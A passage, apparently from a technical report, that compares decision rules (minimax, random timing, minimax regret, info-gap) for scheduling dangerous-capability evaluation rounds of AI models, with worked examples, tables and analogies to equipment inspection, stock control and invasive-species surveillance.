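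The crowding also depends on the horizon, which may be just the end of a budget year. A six-month plan starts with a gap of 0.48 months and a three-year plan with a gap of 1.19 months, so a developer with the longer plan initially tests less than half as often, though the danger is the same. One remedy is to make a new 12-month plan after every round. Each new plan starts with a gap of 0.68 months, so the developer always tests at that interval and the tests never crowd together. But the interval still depends on the choice of 12 months, and doubling the planning period would lengthen it by about 40 per cent.

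The assumption that inspections stop at discovery may not hold for AI developers either. A machine's owner can stop inspecting once an inspection finds the fault, but a developer who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon still has to test it for cyberattack skills and other dangers, often in the same round. If all scheduled rounds go ahead regardless, equal spacing is the minimax schedule. Its worst case is 49, compared with 69.1 for Derman's 35-round schedule.

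Guarding against the worst case also increases the loss when the worst case doesn't happen. With a constant hazard of 0.01, the average loss over the year is about 11 for testing every two months and about 34 for Derman's schedule. However, the worst-case loss is 106 for testing every two months and only 35 for Derman's schedule. Which is better depends on how much weight the developer gives the worst case. A developer who minimises regret, which is a less cautious rule, will count the extra 23 against Derman's schedule.

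The minimax policy can be not to test at all. Beichelt considers an owner who replaces each failed unit with a new one indefinitely. If nothing is known about the units' lifetimes and the loss is proportional to the delay in detecting a failure, the minimax policy is never to inspect or replace anything. In the worst case each new unit fails at once, so inspections and replacements cost money without preventing any loss. The AI counterpart would be a dangerous capability that returns immediately each time a developer removes it by retraining. Few people would accept that possibility as a reason to stop testing. Beichelt notes that inspection becomes worthwhile if each further month of delay does more harm than the last. It also becomes worthwhile if the average lifetime is known and inspection and replacement do not cost too much.

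### Random timing

In all these calculations the capability appears at the worst possible moment, just after a round. If the developer picks the dates at random and keeps them secret, no moment is certain to be just after a round. Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) treats the choice of dates as a game between an inspector with a fixed number of inspections and an opponent who chooses when the event happens. The inspector tries to minimize the expected loss from the opponent's best choice.

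The simplest case is one hidden round on a horizon of length 1, with a free check at the end. With a fixed date, the best choice is the middle, and the worst delay is 1/2. With a random date, let g(y) be the probability density of holding the round at time y. Suppose the opponent considers postponing the event from y to a slightly later moment. Postponing by a small amount s shortens the delay by s in nearly every case. But there is a chance of g(y)s that the hidden round falls in between, and then the capability goes unnoticed until the end, adding a delay of about 1 − y. The opponent gains nothing by postponing if the two effects cancel, which requires

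g(y) = 1/(1 − y)

The total probability reaches one at y = 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, so the round always happens before that point. The expected delay is 1/e, about 0.37, for an event at any time up to 0.63, and less for a later event. Random timing thus reduces the worst expected delay by about a quarter without adding a round. To apply the rule, the developer draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and holds the round at time 1 − e^(−u).

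For a developer with fixed annual rounds and one extra round in between, the extra round would fall at a randomly drawn time in the first 7.6 months. The worst expected delay would be 4.4 months, compared with 6 months for a round fixed at mid-year. But the longest possible delay would rise from six months to almost a year, because the draw could put the extra round in the first week and the capability could appear the day after.

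Random timing is more clearly useful when the person under inspection can react to the dates. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who evades tax on current sales. Inspectors can detect the evasion only while it is happening, so a taxpayer who knew the inspection date would start paying just before it. The emergence of a new capability doesn't depend on the evaluation dates, but a product team that knows the date of the next round might hold back a risky update until the day after.

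Viscolani proposes scheduling checks by a Poisson process, in which they occur at random and the time since the last check does not help predict the next. He shows that if the rate of checks never falls, the mean delay in detecting a failure is at most one divided by the rate at the moment of failure, and exactly that if the rate is constant. The constant-rate delay is twice the average under evenly spaced checks at the same frequency, because Poisson checks sometimes cluster and leave long gaps.

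The developer can compensate by testing more often. With a constant hazard, the monthly cost becomes c/τ + λdτ, where τ is now the average gap, and is lowest when τ = √(c/(λd)). At a hazard of 0.01, the average gap is 1.4 months instead of 2, and the cost is 1.4 a month instead of 1. Complete unpredictability therefore raises the cost by 41 per cent.

If nobody can react to the dates, a simpler method is to space the rounds evenly and randomize only the starting date. If the rounds are τ apart and the first is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first τ months, the expected delay is τ/2 no matter when the capability appears, and the delay never exceeds τ. In Diamond's optimal policies, too, one random quantity determines all the dates. But anyone who sees two rounds can work out the rest, so this method does little to stop a team from timing its updates around them.

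### What one known fact is worth

A developer may be able to defend only one fact about the timing. Roeloffs (1963), in *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, assumed that the planner knows one percentile of the failure distribution, that is, the date by which the failure will have happened with a given probability. He found the minimax schedule for this case and compared it with Derman's.

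A version with a fixed number of rounds shows how such a fact helps. Suppose the developer has 12 rounds for 12 months and knows that the capability has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the first six. The other 90 per cent could all fall in the last six months. With n₁ rounds evenly spaced in the first half and n₂ in the second, the gaps are 6/n₁ and 6/n₂ months. The worst expected delay is then

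0.1 × 6/n₁ + 0.9 × 6/n₂

The worst expected delay is lowest when the number of rounds in each half is proportional to the square root of the probability that the event occurs in that half. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio is 1 to 3, so the developer holds three rounds in the first half, two months apart, and nine in the second, 0.67 months apart. The worst expected delay is then 0.8 months, compared with 1.0 for equal spacing.

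This improvement depends on the 10 per cent being right. If the true chance of emergence in the first half is above 25 per cent, the worst expected delay is longer than with equal spacing. The longest possible delay also increases from one month to two. The developer accepts a longer delay in a case it considers unlikely, which is reasonable only if it has good evidence for the percentile.

Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance policies when failure distribution of equipment is only partially known*, added the assumption that the failure rate rises over time, and found the minimax schedule by dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem in stages. If the developer knows only a percentile, the whole 10 per cent could fall on the first day. This is impossible if the hazard never decreases, because the hazard would have to be very high on the first day and then drop almost to zero.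 At most 5.1 per cent can then fall in the first three months. The developer therefore needs fewer early rounds and can move one more to the second half.

The table gives the best division of 12 rounds under different states of knowledge, assuming even spacing within each half of the year.

| What the developer knows about the first six months | Rounds in first half | Rounds in second half | Worst expected delay (months) |
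|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Chance of emergence between 5 and 25 per cent | 4 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Chance of emergence exactly 10 per cent | 3 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Exactly 10 per cent, and the hazard never falls | 2 | 10 | 0.69 |

The second row is a simple case of a probability box. A full box has two curves, which give the lowest and highest plausible chance that the capability has appeared by each date. The planner prepares for the worst distribution between the curves. In the running example, constant hazards from 0.001 to 0.1 put the chance of emergence in the first six months between 0.6 and 45 per cent. With bounds that wide, the best division is again equal spacing, with two intervals of six months.

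### Knowing the average wait

If the planner knows the average time to failure but nothing else about the distribution, the crowding disappears. Beichelt proved that the minimax schedule for this case is strictly periodic. Let μ be the average wait. With rounds every τ months, the expected number of rounds until discovery is at most μ/τ + 1, and the delay is at most τ, so the expected total cost is at most

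c(μ/τ + 1) + dτ

This bound is lowest at τ = √(μc/d), which doesn't depend on any horizon.

A constant hazard of 0.01 has an average wait of 100 months, for which the formula gives an interval of 1.4 months. A developer who also knew that the hazard was constant would test every two months. Not knowing the shape of the distribution therefore shortens the interval by 29 per cent, whatever the average wait. Part of the reason is that distributions with the same average can have very different risks. For example, a capability with an even chance of appearing either now or in 200 months also has an average wait of 100 months. Beichelt's proof uses an earlier result by Hoeffding, which allows him to look for the worst case only among distributions that, like this one, put all the probability on two dates.

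The average wait is dangerous to rely on for AI, however, because some capabilities may never appear. Even a 1 per cent chance that a capability never appears makes the average wait infinite, and the formula then gives an infinite interval, however likely the capability is to appear next month. A percentile avoids this problem because a 10 per cent chance of emergence within six months means the same thing whether or not the remaining 90 per cent includes the possibility that the capability never appears.

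### Several priors at once

An analyst can also replace a single prior with a set of priors and find which schedules are best under at least one of them. Fischer (2023), in *A Comparison Between a Frequentist, Bayesian and Imprecise Bayesian Approach*, applied this method to a simulated pump that develops a defect, which inspections can catch before it causes a breakdown. The engineer knows how often defects arise, but knows only that the rate at which they lead to breakdowns is between 0.01 and 0.1 a month.

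A common way to express such ignorance is a flat prior, which makes every rate in the range equally likely. Fischer objects that the engineer knows just as little about the average time from defect to breakdown, which is one divided by the rate, and a flat prior on that time gives much more weight to low rates. He therefore used four priors, each flat for a different description of the same unknown, and compared the best inspection intervals under each as data on breakdowns accumulated. The intervals below minimise the pump's downtime.

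| Breakdowns observed | Shortest best interval (days) | Longest best interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | Never inspect |
| 2 | 52 | 119 |
| 10 | 49 | 61 |
| 60 | 49 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 47.5 | 47.8 |

The true optimum was 47.8 days. With no data, the flat prior on the rate gave a single answer of 72 days, which was about 50% too long, with no indication of how uncertain it was. The set of priors did show the uncertainty, and data from ten breakdowns removed most of it. But an AI developer has no such data. The pump's engineer also had firm limits on the unknown rate, but still could not rule out never inspecting.

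A developer with a set of acceptable intervals still has to choose one. Fischer mentions other rules that return a single interval, such as Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expectation over all the priors. With the three Beta priors for 36 quiet months, Γ-maximin gives 1.2 months, the interval for the most pessimistic prior, because the monthly cost rises with the expected hazard. Adding an even more pessimistic prior would shorten the interval further, so the choice of the most extreme prior determines the result, just as the choice of the extreme hazard does for a range of hazards.

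### A hard limit on delay

A developer can choose a schedule without knowing the hazard by limiting the detection delay, for example by requiring that no dangerous capability go undetected for more than two months. Any schedule whose longest gap is within the limit is acceptable, whatever the hazard and whether the capability arrives gradually or in a jump. The schedule with the fewest rounds has equal gaps as long as the limit allows, which means six rounds a year for a two-month limit.

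This rule suits harms that take time to become possible, unlike the running example, where each month of delay adds the same damage. If people outside the company would need about two months to discover a new capability and learn to misuse it, a shorter delay does little harm, but a longer one could do a great deal. A limit just under two months then prevents most of the damage, and extra rounds add little. Where harm starts on the first day, the limit is only a convention, and a schedule that meets it may still allow serious losses.

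The limit has to cover the time from when a capability appears until the developer has results. If a round takes two weeks and tests the model as it stood on the first day, a capability that appears on the second day goes unnoticed until the next round is complete. Under a two-month limit, rounds must start no more than a month and a half apart, which means eight rounds a year instead of six. The guarantee also fails if a round misses the capability.

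A developer can keep a hard limit on the delay and still vary the timing by drawing each gap between rounds at random between half the limit and the full limit. A product team then knows only the window in which the next round will fall. The average gap is three-quarters of the limit, so the developer needs a third more rounds than with equal spacing at the full limit.

A limit on delay would be more useful here than a limit on the probability of an undetected capability, because it requires only a judgment about how long is too long. Nakagawa (1980) scheduled checks of a standby electric generator often enough to guarantee an upper bound on the probability that it had already failed when needed. A developer could similarly require that the chance of an undetected capability never exceed 5 per cent, but would need to know the hazard to choose the interval, which could be 51 months at a hazard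 of 0.001 but only half a month at 0.1. An outside auditor can check compliance with a limit on delay from the dates of the rounds, though in a period of rapid progress the developer might prefer to express the limit as a ratio of effective compute.

The developer still has to choose the limit, and can check the choice against the cost formula. An interval of L months is best for a constant hazard of 2c/(dL²). With the costs of the running example, a one-month limit corresponds to a hazard of 0.04 a month, two months to 0.01, and six months to 0.0011. A one-year limit corresponds to 0.0003, which is below the bottom of the range, so testing once a year is dominated by testing more often.

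## Schedules that minimise regret

Testing every 0.63 months is the best schedule for a hazard of 0.1 a month. If the true hazard is 0.001 a month, that schedule costs 1.60 a month, five times the 0.32 that the best interval would cost. The minimax rule does not account for this waste because it uses only the highest hazard in the range.

The absolute regret of a schedule is its loss minus the loss of the best schedule for the true hazard, and its relative regret is the first loss divided by the second. The minimax-regret schedule is the one whose largest regret over the range of hazards is smallest.

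The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) explains why he did not minimise the largest loss instead. A man suspects that his ladder is defective. He loses 1 if he replaces it. If he uses it, he loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Minimising his largest loss means throwing the ladder away however strongly tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage considered absurd.

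*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compares minimax with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 for minimax and about 4 per cent lower, at 0.329, for minimax regret.

### Two compromise intervals

The calculation is easiest with frequencies. Let n be the number of rounds a month and n* the best number for the true hazard, √(λd/(2c)). The monthly cost is then cn + cn*²/n and its lowest value is 2cn*, so the absolute regret is

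c(n − n*)²/n

For any chosen frequency n, regret is largest at the end of the hazard range whose best frequency is further from n. The developer therefore minimises the maximum regret by choosing the average of the two best frequencies, which is equally far from both. In the running example (c = 1, d = 50, hazard between 0.001 and 0.1), the best frequencies at the two ends are 0.158 and 1.581 rounds a month. Their average is 0.870, or one round every 1.15 months.

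Relative regret is

½(n/n* + n*/n)

which depends only on the ratio of n to n*. Its largest value is smallest when n exceeds the lower frequency by the same factor as it falls short of the higher one. The best choice is then the geometric mean of the extreme frequencies or, equivalently, of the extreme intervals: √(0.63 × 6.3) = 2.0 months.

| Rule | Interval (months) | Monthly cost at hazard 0.001 | Monthly cost at hazard 0.1 | Largest absolute regret | Largest relative regret |
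|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against the highest hazard | 0.63 | 1.60 | 3.16 | 1.28 | 5.05 |
| Minimise absolute regret | 1.15 | 0.90 | 3.74 | 0.58 | 2.84 |
| Minimise relative regret | 2.0 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 2.34 | 1.74 |
| Lowest attainable cost | 6.3 or 0.63 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0 | 1 |

The two-month interval does well on relative regret because that measure treats a 74 per cent overrun the same whether the loss is small or large. In absolute terms, the overruns are 0.23 and 2.34 a month. Where most of the loss is harm to other people, the absolute overrun matters more than the percentage, which favours the 1.15-month interval.

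Savage thought the rule acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with the losses that serious alternatives could bring, and did not claim that it suits every problem. The example meets that condition. Suppose a colleague has heard that the hazard is low and proposes testing every six months. The developer can reply that the regret from the 1.15-month interval never exceeds 0.58 a month, about seven rounds a year, whereas the regret from the six-month interval could reach 12 a month.

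Savage also gave a case where the rule fails. Someone offers an even-money bet on whether car makers will have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. No one can state an objective probability, so following the rule means tossing a coin to choose a side, although almost anyone would have bet that the engine would still be in use. The same objection applies when a developer considers a hazard of 0.1 very unlikely, because the rule doesn't take that opinion into account.

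The opinion can be compared with the probabilities that would justify each schedule. If the hazard is either 0.001 or 0.1, the interval that minimises expected cost is 1.15 months when the higher hazard has a 30 per cent chance, and two months when it has a 9 per cent chance. Guarding only against the highest hazard amounts to treating it as certain.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a middle course, in which the planner states only limits on the probabilities and prepares for the worst distribution within them. If the developer can justify a limit of 10 per cent on the probability of the higher of the two hazards, minimising the largest expected regret gives an interval of 1.9 months instead of 1.15. A limit above 30 per cent would leave the interval at 1.15 months.

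### The same problem in stock control

Businesses face this calculation when they decide how much stock to order at a time. A shop sells D units a year, pays S for each order and pays h to store one unit for a year. If it orders Q units at a time, its annual cost is

SD/Q + hQ/2

The best size, √(2SD/h), is called the economic order quantity, or EOQ. The same formula gives the best evaluation interval, with c in place of SD and λd in place of h.

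Lowe and Schwarz (1983), in *Parameter estimation for the EOQ lot‐size model*, assumed that a manager knows only a range for each of the three inputs. *A Study on EOQ Model Involving Estimate Errors*, by Kim, Hwang and Kim, gives their solution. To minimise the largest cost ratio, the manager orders the geometric mean of the smallest and largest best order sizes, which is the fourth root of 4 × (lowest SD × highest SD) / (lowest h × highest h). For the evaluation schedule, this is the fourth root of 4/(0.05 × 5) = 16, or 2 months.

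Yu (1997) also studied the order-quantity model with uncertain demand and costs, looking for a policy that performs well in every scenario. Yu derived analytical results for the case where the inputs are known only to lie within ranges.

Kim and colleagues criticise Lowe and Schwarz's method because it combines extreme values that may never occur together. In one of their examples, the formula gives an order of 1,618 units, although no possible combination of inputs has a best order below about 1,630.

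The criticism also applies to evaluations when severity is uncertain. If d may be anything from 5 to 500, minimising relative regret again gives an interval of two months, but the cost can be as much as five times the minimum. If the developer has good reason to rule out a capability that is both very likely and very damaging, so that λd cannot exceed 5, the interval lengthens to 3.6 months and the cost is at most 2.9 times the minimum.

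### The price of ignorance

The largest cost ratio shows how much a developer may lose by not knowing the hazard. If the top of the range is K times the bottom, the geometric-mean interval has a largest ratio of

½(K^(1/4) + K^(−1/4))

The fourth root arises because the best interval varies with the square root of the hazard, and the geometric mean is halfway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates*, which extends Lowe and Schwarz's work, also finds that cost sensitivity grows as the fourth root of input uncertainty.

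| Highest hazard divided by lowest | Largest cost ratio, geometric-mean interval | Largest cost ratio, guarding against the highest hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.05 | 50.0 |

With a tenfold range, a developer loses at most 17 per cent by not knowing the hazard, so better forecasting would save little. The loss can reach 74 per cent with a hundredfold range, and with a 10,000-fold range the cost may be five times the minimum. These maximum losses occur only if the hazard is at one end of the range. At a hazard of 0.01, the two-month interval is optimal.

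Knowing the hazard exactly would save a developer that runs evaluations every 1.15 months at most 0.58 times the price of a round per month, or about seven rounds' worth a year. Spending more than that on estimating the hazard would therefore not be worthwhile if the estimate were used only to set the interval.

### Cost per month or per detection

Absolute regret depends on how the developer counts costs. The calculations above use the cost per month. A developer could instead count the total cost until a round finds the capability, which is approximately the monthly cost divided by the hazard. Absolute regret then becomes

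(d/2)(τ − τ*)²/τ

where τ* is the best interval for the true hazard. By the same argument as before, the best choice is now the average of the extreme intervals, about 3.5 months (3.4 with the exact formula). The developer would test only a third as often as under the monthly count, with the same hazards and the same costs.

Counting costs per detection instead of per month means dividing by the hazard, which magnifies the costs when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 0.001 a month, the capability takes 83 years to appear on average, and the per-detection count includes every round held in that time. Few developers plan evaluations that far ahead, so the monthly count suits a schedule meant to last a few years.

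Relative regret avoids the problem. Dividing by the hazard changes a schedule's loss and the lowest attainable loss by the same factor, so their ratio barely changes and the answer is still two months.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret also depends on which schedules the developer compares. Suppose a developer can test every 1.0 or 1.2 months and wants to minimise absolute regret. The table shows the effect of adding a six-month option.

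| Interval (months) | Monthly cost at hazard 0.001 | Monthly cost at hazard 0.1 | Largest regret without the six-month option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 3.50 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | 0.86 | 3.83 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 6.0 | 0.32 | 15.17 | – | 11.67 |

Given a choice between intervals of 1.0 and 1.2 months, the developer chooses 1.0, but it chooses 1.2 if six months is also available. The six-month interval is far too risky to choose, but it would perform well if the hazard were 0.001. Including it makes frequent testing look more wasteful at that hazard, which counts more against the 1.0-month interval. Relative regret has the same weakness. A developer who minimises it picks two months over three, but picks three if six months is also available.

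Savage discusses this objection, which he credits to Herman Chernoff. He compares the behaviour to that of a customer who takes a duck instead of a chicken on learning that the butcher also has geese. Savage accepts that nobody can claim a rule which allows this finds the best option, but he defends it as a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what "best" means. He adds that the behaviour is natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. Choosing a schedule that has to satisfy several parties is similar. The six-month option gives an adviser who believes the hazard is low a stronger case against monthly testing, and the compromise moves in that adviser's direction.

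Other defenders reply that irrelevant options affect the choice only in limited ways. According to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), adding options does not change minimax regret's choice among the old ones if, in every possible state of the world, at least one old option is still among the best. *Maximin Safety* (2015) infers that minimax regret is immune to decoys, options that are worse than an existing one in every case and serve only to make it look good.

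If a developer compares every interval between 0.63 and 6.3 months, adding weekly or yearly rounds to the options does not change its choice, because neither is best at any hazard in the range. Removing options can still change the choice. For example, if a regulator bans intervals longer than three months, a developer who minimises relative regret moves from 2.0 to 1.7 months, even though a 2.0-month interval is still allowed. The developer would stay at 2.0 months if it measured regret against the full range of intervals, including the banned ones.

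Anderson and Zachary worry more about manipulation, since anyone allowed to propose options can influence the result. They suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one, which makes an extreme proposal less influential. In the example above, however, median regret still changes the choice from 1.0 to 1.2 months. They also prove that no rule based on ordinary regret can ignore irrelevant options unless it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. The proof assumes at least three options and a rule that responds smoothly to changes in regret. A developer who wants to avoid both menu dependence and probabilities therefore can't use a rule based on regret.

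### The ends of the range

Under both kinds of regret, the interval depends only on the highest and lowest hazards. Zachary (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*. If the planner chooses a single number and the cost curves bend upward, as they do here, two extreme scenarios always determine the minimax-regret choice. Adding a hundred more hazards between 0.001 and 0.1 would therefore not change the schedule.

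Britain's electricity system operator, for example, uses minimax regret each year to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure. For its 2015 report it considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary found that two of them alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Both were minor scenarios that the operator had added to five main ones.

The operator still has to use judgment to adjust the method's result. In 2025 it began adding a risk premium to the minimax-regret result, and the government's Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported this as an ad hoc step. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) explained that the premium had become necessary partly because the regret analysis now included fewer scenarios.

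The next table shows how the evaluation interval changes with the range of hazards.

| Range of monthly hazards | Guard against the highest hazard (months) | Minimise absolute regret (months) | Minimise relative regret (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.23 | 3.6 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.26 | No answer |
| 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

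Relative regret is very sensitive to the lowest hazard in the range, which a record without events barely constrains. As that hazard approaches zero, the interval between tests that minimises relative regret grows without limit. At zero hazard, the best schedule is never to test, which costs nothing, so the ratio of any testing schedule's cost to the best schedule's cost is infinite.

Minimising absolute regret still works when the range of possible hazards includes zero. The best evaluation frequency is then half the frequency that would be best for the highest hazard in the range, so a developer who doubts that the capability will ever appear needs to justify only that highest value.

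The result also depends on describing the uncertainty as a range of constant hazards. If each scenario is instead an exact date on which the capability appears, the best schedule in hindsight is a single round immediately after that date, at a cost of 1 whatever the date. Absolute regret is then the cost minus 1 in every scenario. Subtracting 1 hardly affects the comparison between schedules, so minimising absolute regret gives almost the same schedule as minimax over all possible timings.

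## Info-gap schedules and the dispute about them

A developer who cannot defend a highest plausible hazard may still know how much cost it can accept. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions of this kind. An info-gap analysis has three parts, which for an evaluation schedule are:

- a cost model, here the monthly cost c/τ + λdτ/2
- an estimate of the hazard and ever wider sets of alternatives around it, such as every hazard within 50 per cent of the estimate, then every hazard within 100 per cent, and so on
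- a cost limit, r, which the schedule must not exceed

A schedule's robustness is the size of the largest set in which every hazard keeps the cost within r, and the developer chooses the most robust schedule. Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that the developer need not know how wrong the hazard estimate is. The sets usually grow without bound, so the analysis has no worst case. Ben-Haim calls the approach robust-satisficing, where "satisficing" means settling for a good enough result instead of seeking the best one.

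### A cost limit in place of a highest hazard

With rounds every τ months, the cost reaches r when the hazard is

2(r − c/τ)/(dτ)

This is the largest hazard that the interval can bear. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives the most robust interval,

τ = 2c/r

which can bear a hazard of r²/(2cd). The rounds then cost c/τ = r/2 a month, so half of the permitted cost goes on evaluation and half is left for expected harm.

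In the running example (c = 1, d = 50), a cost limit of r = 2 gives an interval of one month, which tolerates a hazard of up to 0.04. A limit of 4 gives an interval of half a month, which tolerates up to 0.16. The tolerable hazard grows with the square of r, so tolerating a hundredfold higher hazard requires a tenfold higher cost limit.

| Interval (months) | Largest tolerable hazard, r = 1 | Largest tolerable hazard, r = 2 | Largest tolerable hazard, r = 4 |
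|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over the limit at any hazard | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 6.3 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

A developer who accepts a higher cost therefore tests more often, because r covers the cost of testing as well as the harm, and the developer uses any increase in r to guard against higher hazards, at which long intervals are very expensive. A strict limit of 1 leaves so little money for rounds that two months is the most robust interval.

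A developer could instead set separate limits on spending and expected harm. With both limits at 1, the developer tests once a month, as often as the money allows, and can again tolerate a hazard of 0.04. If the limits were 1.5 for spending and 0.5 for harm, the tolerable hazard would fall to 0.03.

The most robust interval does not normally depend on the developer's original estimate. If r is 2, the true hazard can be four times an estimate of 0.01, or twenty times an estimate of 0.002, before the cost exceeds the limit. The most robust interval is one month in both cases. Because cost rises steadily with the hazard, the worst hazard in any set is the highest one, so the most robust interval is the one that stays within the limit up to the highest hazard, wherever the sets are centred. The estimate matters only if it is above 0.04, when no schedule can meet the limit even if the estimate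 is exactly right.

Under info-gap, the developer chooses a cost limit, r, instead of the highest hazard it would choose under minimax. Setting r at 3.16, for instance, gives an interval of 0.63 months, which is also the minimax interval for hazards up to 0.1. This helps only if the developer can defend a cost limit more easily than a highest hazard. Ben-Haim's examples of such limits are a break-even return and a requirement set by law or by stakeholders. An evaluation budget alone does not determine r, because r also includes the value placed on harm.

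### When the estimate decides the schedule

Now suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the capability appears at an unknown level of effective compute. The developer's best guess is 100 times today's level, and it plans to scale to 10,000 times. Effective compute doubles every four months, and the developer has money for six evaluation rounds. It wants to limit the loss from delay to 200, the loss from four months, or one doubling, of undetected capability.

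A round meets the limit for any capability that appeared during the last doubling of compute, so six rounds can cover six doublings. The most robust schedule places three of those doublings below the guess and three above it. If the guess is 100 times today's compute, the rounds are at 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 times and cover thresholds from 12.5 to 800 times. The schedule therefore meets the limit even if the guess is wrong by up to a factor of eight in either direction.

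The schedule is of very little use outside that region. The table compares it with a schedule of six rounds spread over the whole plan, each at 4.6 times the compute of the one before.

| True threshold (multiple of today's compute) | Delay with rounds around the guess | Delay with rounds spread over the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 months | 4.9 months |
| 110 | 3.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 1,000 | Not found | 4.4 months |

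The spread-out schedule never leaves a capability undetected for more than about nine months. But its info-gap robustness is zero, because the delay would exceed the four-month limit if the threshold were just above the guess. The schedule built around the guess would exceed the limit by more than ten months if the threshold were at twice today's compute, but this doesn't affect its robustness.

If the developer had guessed 10 times today's compute instead of 100, the six rounds would cover thresholds from 1.25 to 80 times today's compute, and 100 would fall outside that range. A tenfold error is quite possible, since changes to the training recipe shifted emergence by up to a hundredfold in Howe's small experiments. If the developer accepts a longer delay, of up to eight months, the six rounds can be a factor of four apart, and the guess can be wrong by a factor of 64 in either direction.

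### Ants and shipping containers

Ecologists have used info-gap theory for a similar problem, in which an invasive species may arrive and spread before anyone finds it. One of their sites is Barrow Island, a nature reserve off north-west Australia where a consortium built a gas plant. According to *Design of the quarantine surveillance for non-indigenous species of invertebrates*, the government approved the project on condition that surveillance for foreign species had a detection power of 0.8.

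*Robustness of surveillance for biosecurity with detection uncertainty* (Davidovitch, Stoklosa and colleagues, 2009) modelled the search for *Pheidole megacephala*, an invasive ant, using both planned sampling and chance sightings by untrained workers. Experts had to estimate many of the inputs, such as how well each method finds the ant and which habitats it can live in. The researchers set a required probability of detection and looked for the surveillance strategy that would still achieve it under the largest errors in those estimates. A higher required probability left less room for error. The evaluation schedule has a similar trade-off, since a lower cost limit reduces the highest hazard it can tolerate.

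The island's later record supports the decision to count the workers. *Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve* reports that, between 2009 and 2015, the workforce made 59 per cent of the detections of species that had got past the border. Staff spent 1.5 million hours on inspections in that period, and no foreign species is known to have established itself. This is an impressive result for the biosecurity system as a whole, but it does not test info-gap theory, because there was no other island or system to compare it with. The method has remained in use there. In *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied it to the Asian house gecko to choose a population threshold that would keep the surveillance decision robust to errors in the model.

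Davidovitch and colleagues also claimed that the best result attainable under the estimate has zero robustness, since a slight error in the estimate may prevent it. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006, disputes this in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009). He gives examples in which the decision that is best under the estimate still meets the requirement despite large errors, because the requirement is less demanding than the best result. The running example supports both claims. At a hazard of 0.01, a two-month interval is best and costs 1 a month. If the limit is also 1, any higher hazard pushes the cost over it, but if the limit is 2, the same interval stays within it up to a hazard of 0.03.

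The study of shipping containers measured robustness differently. *Securing the Border from Invasives* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, considered American port inspections of imported fruit and vegetables. Inspectors largely ignored costs, and the chance that a shipment carried a pest was severely uncertain. An earlier paper, *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen, 2008), looked for inspection rules that keep the expected loss acceptable over the widest range of uncertainty.

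The later study deals with what percentage of containers to inspect. Each uncertain outcome consists of three numbers, and a percentage is more robust if it meets the economic requirement in more of the possible outcomes. The study uses this measure to derive an alternative to the existing inspection programme.

The container study measures the whole safe area, wherever it lies, and needs no estimate. Sniedovich points out in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that this is not info-gap robustness, which is the radius of the largest safe circle around an estimate.

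The difference matters for the compute threshold. Each of the six rounds covers one doubling wherever the developer puts it, so by the container study's measure, six rounds scattered over the plan are as robust as six around the guess. The measure removes the dependence on the guess but provides no basis for choosing between the two arrangements. Like Fischer's flat priors, it also depends on how the developer counts outcomes. A developer who counted equal steps of compute instead of doublings would put all six rounds at the top of the plan, where they would cover 98 per cent of the steps but no threshold below 156 times today's compute.

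### Maximin in another form

One of Sniedovich's two main objections is that info-gap robustness is not new. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he describes it as a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule from the 1940s, which is minimax stated for rewards instead of losses.

His argument about the container study can be adapted to evaluation schedules by treating scheduling as a game. The developer names an interval and a highest hazard H, and an opponent then picks any hazard up to H. The developer scores H if the cost stays within r and receives an unlimited penalty if it does not. The opponent will break the limit whenever that is possible, so with r = 2 the developer's best move is to name an interval of one month and H = 0.04. Maximin therefore gives the same answer as info-gap.

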